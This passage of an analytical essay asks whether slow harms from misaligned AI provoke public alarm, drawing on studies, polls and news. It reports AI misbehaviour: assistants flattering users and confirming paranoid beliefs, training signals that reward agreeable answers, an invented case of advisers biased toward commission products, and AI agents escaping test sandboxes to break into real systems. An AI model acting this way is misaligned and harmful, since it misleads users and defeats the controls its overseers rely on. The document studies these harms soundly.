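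Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for safety work that underestimates harms like this one, which depend on a long history of use, because it concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single answers and identifiable incidents. They give three reasons for this neglect. First, a dangerous answer is easier to notice, since anyone can copy it and show it to others, while a gradual loss of confidence leaves no such record. Second, it is hard to tell what caused the harm. If someone becomes lonelier while using an assistant, the assistant may have caused the loneliness, or the loneliness may have led them to the assistant. Third, testing an answer against a rule is much easier than measuring a change in a person, which requires choosing an outcome, a starting point and a length of time.

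This is a position paper, and Li and colleagues say that repeated use isn't necessarily harmful. The studies they cite have mixed results. In one, three weeks with a flattering assistant left people less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Another assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks and found no significant effects. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but that may be because unhappy people use chatbots more.

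### A rare pattern at a large scale

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides much more data. The researchers had an AI model rate 1.5 million conversations between people and Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Researchers studied conversations with Claude, looking for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, with moral judgments that weren't their own, or with actions that went against their values. They found a severe risk of false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). Anthropic's summary of the study gives rates of about 1 in 2,100 for severe cases involving moral judgments and 1 in 6,000 for those involving actions. In some of the worst conversations, users suspected that conspirators were watching them,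 and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, people sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, and later told Claude they regretted it.

Sharma and colleagues multiply the rate for false beliefs by 100 million conversations a day, which they consider a conservative figure for a popular chatbot:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day

That is nearly 28 million a year. At the average rate, someone who talked to the assistant once a day would have one of these conversations about every three and a half years, but they aren't spread evenly. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. The risk was also higher when users were in distress or already depended on the assistant.

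The 76,000 are conversations that could do harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs of a regretted action in 0.018 percent. At the same volume, that would be 48,000 and 18,000 conversations a day. Both figures may be too low, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and would miss anyone who regretted a decision later and never mentioned it.

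Errors by the rating model could instead make the figures too high. If it wrongly marked 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would account for about 50,000 of the 76,000. Its ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale more than 95 percent of the time, which is good agreement but can't rule out an error rate that small. The daily totals are therefore best read as rough estimates.

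Users didn't seem to mind most of these conversations. Sharma and colleagues looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or judgment and showed signs of regret. But people who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. People who leave ratings may not be typical, but it is hard to see how a company could learn of this harm from complaints.

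In the same rated conversations, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't say why. One possible explanation is that assistants made fewer ordinary mistakes, so people left fewer ratings about those and other problems made up more of the sample.

Whether Claude was misaligned in these cases depends on whether we judge it by what users wanted at the time or by what they would want on reflection. By the first standard it arguably wasn't, since users asked for the scripts and verdicts they got and, according to Anthropic's summary, mostly gave up their judgment voluntarily, with Claude going along. But training a model to give users what they want at the time doesn't reliably make it give them what they would want on reflection. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind that companies use in training to predict which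 answers people will prefer. On 360 prompts designed to invite harmful answers, choosing the answers it scored highest didn't much change how common harmful answers were.

### Giving up sooner

The study that compared the effects of AI to the boiling frog concerns a different harm, the loss of skill and patience. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Some participants worked through a set of problems with an AI assistant that already had the answers, then lost it without warning and faced three more problems alone. Others had no AI at any point. Everyone could skip problems, and nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right.

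The results for the last three problems, after the researchers excluded people who failed basic checks, were:

| Experiment | Solved after AI help | Solved without AI | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, 585 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, 168 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could meet that threshold by copying. The second experiment used a short test beforehand instead. The gap in solving shrank to 6 percentage points, and chance could easily explain the gap in skipping.

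In that experiment, 61 percent of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They did worst, solving 65 percent of the final problems and skipping 13 percent, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with.

Some participants may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing their helper. In the second and third experiments, Liu and colleagues also gave the other group a sidebar and then took it away. But that sidebar contained only general tips or solutions the group had already seen, so they are unlikely to have missed it as much.

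Liu and colleagues suggest that people get used to instant answers, after which working alone feels slower and harder than before. This would be a shifting baseline for effort, in which each request for help seems harmless and the accumulated loss becomes obvious only when it is hard to reverse. The experiments show at most the first step of this process. They lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, so the effect could build up over years or be gone by the next morning.

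Losing a skill isn't always a harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Liu and colleagues reply, in effect, that fractions and reading are different because people need them to learn harder things. That is a good reason to worry about schoolchildren, but a weaker reason to worry about an accountant who has stopped doing long division.

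### A change that users noticed

A misaligned behaviour can reach hundreds of millions of people and still be caught quickly. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it supported even delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called it "a big story" and said several journalists had already contacted him about covering it.

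The cause resembled the problem Christiano described, in which a measure stops matching the goal it stands in for. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which probably favoured agreeable answers. The model then did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model.

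Users liked the update in trials but complained about it days later. The average trial results may have hidden a minority who disliked it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the number of weekly ChatGPT users as 500 million, so if only 1 in 1,000 disliked the change enough to say so, there would be 500,000 complaints. Scale can therefore make a harm easier to notice as well as more damaging, provided some of the people affected recognise it.

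Users could recognise GPT-4o's flattery because it was a sudden change to something they used every day. They remembered how ChatGPT had behaved the week before, could show each other its answers, and knew which company to blame. OpenAI could also undo the change on its own. None of this would be true of a slow drift across many companies' products. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, and if it had added the same flattery in five small steps, users might have got used to each before the next arrived.

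The rollback also removed only the flattery that the update had added. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time before the update. Eight months after the update, Sharma and colleagues found that excessive agreement was the most common way Claude, another company's assistant, risked distorting users' beliefs.

The flattering update is the only one of these harms with both a sudden start and an obvious culprit. The others lack at least one of the features that tend to attract attention, though accumulative risk would acquire several of them at the very end:

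| Harm | Basis | Identified victims | Culprit | Sudden | Dread | Visible measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-ins coming apart from real goals | Argument | Few | Many organisations | No | Low while people get richer | Misleading, because the measures are what fails |
| Gradual disempowerment | Argument | None | None, since competition drives it | No | Low at first | Proposed, such as AI's share of income |
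| Accumulative risk | Thought experiment | Few before the trigger | Many, then an attacker | Only at the end | High at the end | No agreed warning level |
| False beliefs and regretted actions | 1.5 million conversations | Some, mostly unknown to the public | The AI company, though users ask for the answers | No | High in extreme cases | A rate that outsiders can't easily check |
| Loss of skill and patience | Three short experiments | None | Hard to single out | No | Low | Test scores without AI |
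| Flattering GPT-4o update | OpenAI's account and news reports | Few | OpenAI | Yes | Low for most users | Answers that users could compare and share |

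## What has alarmed the public about AI so far?

By the summer of 2023, about half of Americans were uneasy about AI, though no AI system had yet caused a disaster. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the percentages who were more concerned than excited:

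| Survey | All adults | 18 to 29 | 30 to 49 | 50 to 64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| Summer 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the 2021 survey introduced the question with a sentence about programs that learn human tasks, so strict comparisons start in December 2022. Nearly all the rise came in the following eight months. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and in May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a warning about the risk of extinction from AI. Neither event was a disaster, and Pew's figures can't show which mattered more.

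For the next three years the total hardly moved, while the technology improved greatly and many more people began to use it. But concern rose from 42 to 55 percent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 percent among those aged 50 to 64. The survey doesn't test why, but the older group may have got used to AI, as people get used to unusual weather, and younger people may have begun to worry about finding work.

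Pew's question also compares two feelings without measuring how strong they are. Someone who is slightly uneasy and not at all excited gives the same answer as someone who is terrified.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39 percent of Americans think AI does more harm than good, about the same as the 40 percent who thought so in 2023. The share had fallen to 31 percent in 2025 before rising again. Young adults are again the exception. Among those under 30, the share rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026.

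### Worry about jobs

Since at least 2021, job loss has been one of the main reasons Americans give for their concern about AI. Three pollsters have asked about it more than once, and all three found that more people now expect it. Pew found that the share who think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. Gallup, which asks about the next 10 years, found a rise from 73 to 79 percent in a year. Quinnipiac University (2026) found a rise from 56 to 70 percent between April 2025 and March 2026.

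People can worry about a diffuse harm before it has clearly happened. Nobody can say who will lose a job to AI over the next 20 years, and if a firm hires fewer people because of AI, the people it would otherwise have hired won't know.

Americans seem to expect the harm to fall mostly on others, though. In a late 2024 survey reported by MarketingProfs, 72 percent were not concerned about losing their own job or hours to AI. In February 2026, Pew found that 40 percent expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, but only 31 percent expected it to be bad for them personally (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). People may predict that strangers will lose their jobs by 2046 without feeling much alarm.

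Job loss is also unusually familiar for a diffuse harm, since people have worried about machines taking jobs for two centuries. People report much less concern about the subtler harms that researchers have measured among users of AI assistants. Gottfried and colleagues found that 28 percent of adults think chatbots help them to be well informed, while only 5 percent think chatbots make them less informed. About half of adults use chatbots, so the 5 percent amounts to roughly one user in ten. The share of users who are actually less informed may be higher, since users rarely recognise this harm.

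### September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By 24 July the trade press was reporting who was responsible, as in SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) covered OpenAI's own report on 27 August. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests in three incidents.

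The largest wave of coverage came later, after a researcher called Jacob Coxon announced on X on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) says that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that he agreed, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

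The next day, TIME published an interview with Coxon, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026). *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026), an article for the American broadcaster NPR, reported that by 12 September the resignation and the Hugging Face break-in were together capturing public attention. Coxon's post had 104 million views within about a day, according to a personal newsletter, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several.

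The resignation drew more attention than the break-in, even though it hurt nobody. It was much easier to report because it had a date, a named person and a blunt accusation, while the facts about Hugging Face had come out in stages over several weeks. It also had what Kasperson and colleagues call signal value, since the public can't inspect AI models and has to judge the danger partly by how the people who build them behave. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. This time, important staff who had stayed at the company endorsed the warning.

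The break-in may still have been necessary. Hall (2026) reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Coxon told an interviewer incidents like it had helped persuade him to speak out. Readers who had heard about the break-in also had a recent example to connect with his warning. Hall quotes a security researcher, Artem Dinaburg, who regards the incidents so far as mostly ordinary security failures. If Dinaburg is right, the break-in gave the public less reason to fear extinction than the coverage implied, though it was still a good reason to want better security.

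### Did September make people more worried?

Polls taken just afterwards found widespread concern. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a survey of 2,064 adults for the news site Politico on 13 to 15 September. In total, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity: 17 percent thought it almost certain, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

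Neither figure is reported with an earlier answer to the same question, so neither shows a change. The polls were published two weeks apart, and the 10-point gap between them gives some idea of how much the wording matters.

Questions about the pace of AI development show how easily one could go wrong. In February 2026, 63 percent of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In May, YouGov (2026), another polling firm, put the share who thought development was too fast at 71 percent. In October it was 64 percent, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Someone who put the three in a row would conclude that concern rose in the spring and then fell after the most alarming month of news about AI so far. The likelier explanation for the first change is that Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16 percent chose it, while YouGov's published answers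 add up to 100 percent without it. Among those who gave Pew an opinion, the share was:

63 / (63 + 19 + 2) = 75 percent

That is higher than YouGov's figure three months later. Our World in Data notes in its *Data update* that comparable opinion data on AI over long periods are rare.

Since 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might wipe out the human race. The share who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 46 percent in April 2023 to 36 percent by late 2024, then rose again during 2025. The fall looks like the fading of attention that Downs described, since nothing had happened by late 2024 to make extinction less likely.

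YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports the latest results. The share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. The question was identical, so the change is real, but it covers three years and can't show what happened in September. The split also suggests that frightening events don't alarm everybody. President Trump had played down the danger, and some of his supporters may have followed his lead. Politico's poll found a smaller division on a different question, with 70 percent of Kamala Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters seeing at least a moderate risk.

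Quinnipiac asked people in March, and again after September, whether AI would do more harm or good in their day-to-day lives. In the later poll, 53 percent said more harm, little changed from March. This is some evidence that the coverage didn't make people more worried about AI in general. But someone could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer to this question, so the coverage's effect on the fear Coxon was talking about remains unknown.

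### What voters put first

AI was not a leading issue in the 2026 congressional elections, which is surprising if 17 percent of Americans really think it is almost certain to destroy humanity. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), published five days before the 3 November vote, reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities.

Politicians' staff had expected this. In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staffers which three issues would matter most to voters. Inflation was named by 93 percent of them, and AI or data centres by 6 percent. They were guessing about other people, and the survey came before the summer's break-ins. Still, members of Congress rely on such guesses to decide what to spend time on.

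People can be very concerned about AI and still give it low priority. Politico asked whether AI would *eventually* destroy humanity, and a person may think that nearly certain but centuries away. Some worry about AI may also be counted under the economy, as worry about jobs tends to be.

Voting on AI is also hard if the parties don't offer a clear choice. In July 2026, 51 percent of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party's policies on AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. People who think the government would regulate AI badly have less reason to demand regulation.

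When pollsters propose a measure, most people support it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In Politico's poll, 48 percent preferred to pause and 31 percent to continue. Most respondents seem to want something milder than a ban, as CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concludes. The Brighter Side's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* describes a survey from earlier in 2026 in which majorities across party lines already thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

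But agreeing with a pollster takes a few seconds, so these answers are much better evidence of what people would accept than of what they would work for. A few people have done more, including the demonstrators who marched through San Francisco on 11 July to "Stop the AI Race", two months before Coxon resigned.

### Votes against data centres

The clearest public action so far has been against data centres, the buildings that house the computers that run AI systems. On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict them, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that voters sided against data centres almost every time. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

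Opponents talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution, which are mostly diffuse harms. A higher electricity price costs each household a little every month rather than killing people on a particular day. Yet RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29 percent of people named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, 24 percent named blackouts and 21 percent named job loss.

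A data centre makes these harms much easier to act on. It has an address and an owner, and residents can see it from the road. Their utility bill arrives every month, and they can compare it with last year's. They can also stop the project themselves, without waiting for Congress or an agreement with China. Olson, who expected large groups to stay quiet, made an exception for voting.

The results don't show that nearly all Americans oppose data centres. Opponents are more likely to organise a vote where many people already agree with them, and towns that welcome a data centre for its tax revenue have little reason to hold a vote. The results are also weak evidence of concern about misaligned AI. A town that rejects a data centre over electricity bills would presumably object just as much if the AI running there were perfectly safe.

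### Bills before Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies.

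Lawmakers surely noticed the events of the summer and September, but a bill needs only a sponsor, so it is even weaker evidence of public demand than a law is. The main tools in these proposals also suit dangers that an evaluator can find by testing a model. A test before release wouldn't detect a fall in workers' share of national income, or show how well people will reason after ten years of asking an assistant for answers.

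### Two deaths and a percentage

Laws about chatbots and suicide have come faster, after cases with identified victims. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

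Character.AI announced new safeguards when Garcia sued, and a year later said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT about a month after the Raines' lawsuit. On 13 October 2025, California's governor signed a law, SB 243, that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The companies must also remind users they know are children, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is a machine.

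Two weeks later OpenAI published a statistic. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that about 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

Newspapers did this multiplication and reported the result, but laws prompted by that figure are much harder to name than laws prompted by the two deaths.

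This comparison can't isolate the identifiable victim effect, which large experiments have mostly failed to find. Like the original letters about Rokia, the cases differ in much more than whether anyone knew the victims' names. Setzer and Raine were children, and their parents had records of the conversations, a company to blame and lawyers who could demand damages. The statistic doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. Many of the 1.2 million would have been thinking about suicide anyway, and some may have got useful help from the conversation.

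The order of events doesn't prove what caused the laws, either. Two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for children on 28 October 2025, the day after OpenAI published its figure. The figure is very unlikely to have prompted the bill, since legislation usually takes more than a day to draft. Similarly, state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, before Raine died, so Raine's death can't have prompted that bill, though it may have helped it pass.

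Setzer's death is a more plausible cause, because Garcia campaigned for the California bill and its supporters cited her son's case. But legislators had also spent years trying to protect children from social media. In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal rules at Meta that had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and in September the US Federal Trade Commission ordered several companies to explain how they protected young users. Separating these influences would require something like the Olympics in Eisensee and Strömberg's study, which changed how much coverage a disaster got without changing the disaster.

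The statistic may have mattered to OpenAI even if the public paid little attention to it. The company published it alongside an account of changes it had already made to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and engineers can't tell whether such changes work without measuring how often the problem occurs. Although California's law followed the cases of named people, its rules on suicidal thoughts protect every user of a companion chatbot in the state.

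### Do extinction stories crowd out other worries?

Some critics think warnings like Coxon's distract people from the harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then asked how concerned the participants were about various risks.

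Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. People were already much more worried about present harms than about extinction. Quinnipiac's poll in September 2026 fits that ranking fairly well. After three weeks of coverage of Coxon's warning, 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own.

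This is good evidence that a person can hold both worries at once, but weaker evidence about attention, because participants could call every risk serious without having to choose between them. A newspaper's front page has room for only a few stories, and a congressional committee can hold only so many hearings. An extinction warning could push a story about chatbots and loneliness off the news, as the Olympics pushed out distant disasters, even if people who read both stories would worry about both risks.

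## Would slow harms from misaligned AI ever produce public alarm?

Writers on AI risk give roughly four answers. Some think the public won't become alarmed unless something sudden happens. Others expect people to react to a growing problem, as they often have before. People might also become alarmed about something more vivid than the slow harm, or become alarmed about the slow harm itself and still change nothing.

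### Ten years of slightly biased advice

An invented case makes the answers easier to compare. Suppose 20 million people use AI advisers to choose savings accounts, insurance and phone contracts, and each makes 10 such choices a year. The companies that operate the advisers earn commission on some products. Nobody tells the advisers to favour those products, but their training rewards revenue as well as satisfied users. In the first year, 1 recommendation in 100 is for a commission product that costs the user $40 more than an equally good one, and the share rises by 1 in 100 every year. The users' total loss is:

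loss in year t = 20,000,000 × 10 × t/100 × $40 = $80 million × t

That comes to $800 million in the tenth year and $4.4 billion over all ten years, or $220 per user. The advisers are misaligned because their users want the best deal for themselves.

Users would find the bias very hard to notice. Even in the tenth year, the average user gets only one biased recommendation, and it is for a decent product. An online discussion, *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, considers what evidence of misalignment would persuade people. A model caught clearly subverting security measures might, but similar behaviour that looked more benign would not, and the advisers' recommendations all look benign.

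A researcher with a computer program would do much better. Suppose she picks pairs of products where a neutral adviser would recommend the commission product half the time, and the bias raises that share from 50 to 51 percent in the first year and to 60 percent by the tenth. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a bias of size d with a standard statistical test, she needs about this many questions:

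n = 1.96 / d²

| Year | Loss per user that year | Questions needed | Who could detect it | Who could be named as a victim | What could serve as an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 | 19,600 | The operators, or a researcher who already suspected something | Nobody | A leak by an employee |
| 5 | $20 | 784 | Consumer groups and rival companies as well | Someone who lost far more than average | A lawsuit |
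| 10 | $40 | 196 | Almost anyone who ran a test | The same, plus millions with small losses | The collapse of a firm the advisers had recommended |

An automated test could easily ask even 19,600 questions. It is harder to know what a neutral adviser would recommend. A researcher who used last year's adviser as the standard would find a difference of one percentage point every year, however large the total bias had become.

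### No, not without an event

The argument for this answer combines several claims about psychology and the news, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People care less about victims nobody has identified | Large experiments on donations have mostly failed to find this |
| Concern grows more slowly than the number of victims | Fairly good when people see one number by itself, but several large studies found no fall in concern after the first victim |
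| People ignore small, undramatic risks | Mixed. The experiment with the film star's kiss failed to replicate, though drug side effects do make people less sensitive to probability |
| The news covers events more than trends | Strong, and coverage affected American disaster aid |
| People get used to slow change | Good for tweets about the weather, but Bazerman has disowned the best-known experiment on slowly growing dishonesty |

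The argument doesn't depend on people caring less about unidentified victims. If reporters need events to write about and people get used to gradual change, the advisers could still take a little more each year without much comment.

What remains only gives us reason to expect less alarm than if the users had lost $4.4 billion overnight, not to expect no alarm at all. Most Americans came to believe that AI would reduce the number of jobs before any single event showed it, and many gave up aerosol sprays because of a prediction about the ozone layer.

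*Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, a passage cut from a 2018 draft on AI safety research, also reasons from psychology to AI. It uses biases chosen because they had held up when researchers repeated the experiments, as many others had not. That precaution is sensible, but a bias found reliably in the laboratory may still have little to do with whether a whole society stays calm.

Catastrophes may also be harder to worry about than this argument assumes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction had not produced sustained public mobilisation. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives. People can much more easily connect an overpriced insurance policy with their own lives, so this kind of slow harm may have an advantage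 once they know about it.

The answer also depends on what counts as an event. Londoners learned how deadly the 1952 smog had been from a count of deaths. If publishing a count is an event, a consumer group could create one at any time by releasing its tests of the advisers. The claim that alarm needs an event would then rule out very little. It is only interesting if it means the harm itself must be sudden.

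### Permission to be alarmed

People may also stay calm because everyone else seems calm. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) applies this idea to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. It starts from a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, while those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it 10 percent of the time. When all three people in the room were real students, five of the eight groups didn't report the smoke.

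If students in a group had been as likely to respond as students on their own, the chance that at least one in three would respond is:

1 − 0.25³ = 0.98

Only three of the eight groups (38 percent) reported the smoke. Eight groups is a small sample, but the difference from students who were alone is large. Yudkowsky thinks each student wanted to avoid looking panicky, looked calmly at the others, and saw them looking calm too. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

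Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no such alarm, because people could explain away every sign of it. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people learned partly that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. He expected any general panic to arise by coincidence and to focus on "relatively trivial dangers".

The prediction about signs of AGI has held up well. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, AI has passed several tests once proposed as signs of AGI, such as playing Go and creating art, without most people concluding that AGI was close. The same piece gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm. In July 2026 two Chinese companies announced perfect scores at that year's contest, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. But the big wave of coverage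 that September was about a researcher's resignation.

The prediction about panic looks worse, because Jacob Coxon's resignation drew attention to extinction, which is not a trivial concern. Most Americans now tell pollsters they see some risk of AI destroying humanity, so someone who worries about it is much less likely to look foolish than in 2017. But people still disagree about how soon the danger might arrive and what to do about it, so this public concern isn't the shared signal to act that Yudkowsky had in mind.

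People who use the advisers would be in much the same position as the students. A woman who suspected her adviser of bias would see millions of people using theirs without complaint, and might not realise that some of them shared her suspicion. If a regulator published test results and every newspaper reported them, she would know that other users had seen the results too.

### Yes, because people react to growing problems

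In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), the philosopher Stefan Schubert argues that forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster, a mistake he calls sleepwalk bias. For example, Marx expected the ruling classes to do too little to prevent a revolution, and many people expected computers to fail when the year 2000 arrived. Schubert suggests that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it. People also often phrase a warning, which is about what will happen if nobody acts, as a prediction of what will happen.

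Schubert accepts that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster. This is more likely if the disaster arrives too fast, is hard to observe, or seems less pressing to voters than other problems. It is also more likely if conflict or free riding prevents cooperation, or if the problem is technically harder than people thought.

The biased advisers meet about three of these five conditions. Ten years is plenty of time to react, and removing commission from the training would probably not be very hard. But the bias is hard to see, $40 a year won't change many votes, and each user has little reason to investigate on behalf of 20 million others. Sleepwalk bias is therefore a reason to doubt confident predictions that nobody will react, but it gives only modest grounds for optimism here.

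It is also unclear how common the bias is. Readers of Schubert's essay replied with examples of disasters that people failed to prevent, such as the First World War, which followed a month of diplomatic crisis, and the financial crash of 2008. One reader suggested checking a representative sample of past warnings, but thought it would be hard to collect.

Successful warnings also make the record harder to interpret, because the disasters they describe don't happen. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends making predictions conditional. A forecaster might say that the advisers' bias will reach 10 in 100 if nobody tests for it, but stay below 2 in 100 if a regulator tests every year. Then a low figure after ten years of testing wouldn't discredit the warning.

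Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly criticises Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating risks and Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment. Jedlička says both include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood's writers went on strike partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

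This history shows that people resist when a machine threatens their livelihood. It is weaker evidence of how people would respond to the advisers, whose users don't know they are losing anything. Resistance can also fail, and Jedlička accepts that the machine breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

### Does slow change give institutions time?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Companies have to turn new AI methods into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Narayanan's slides on the argument compare this to the electrification of factories and list laws and norms among the limits on the speed of change.

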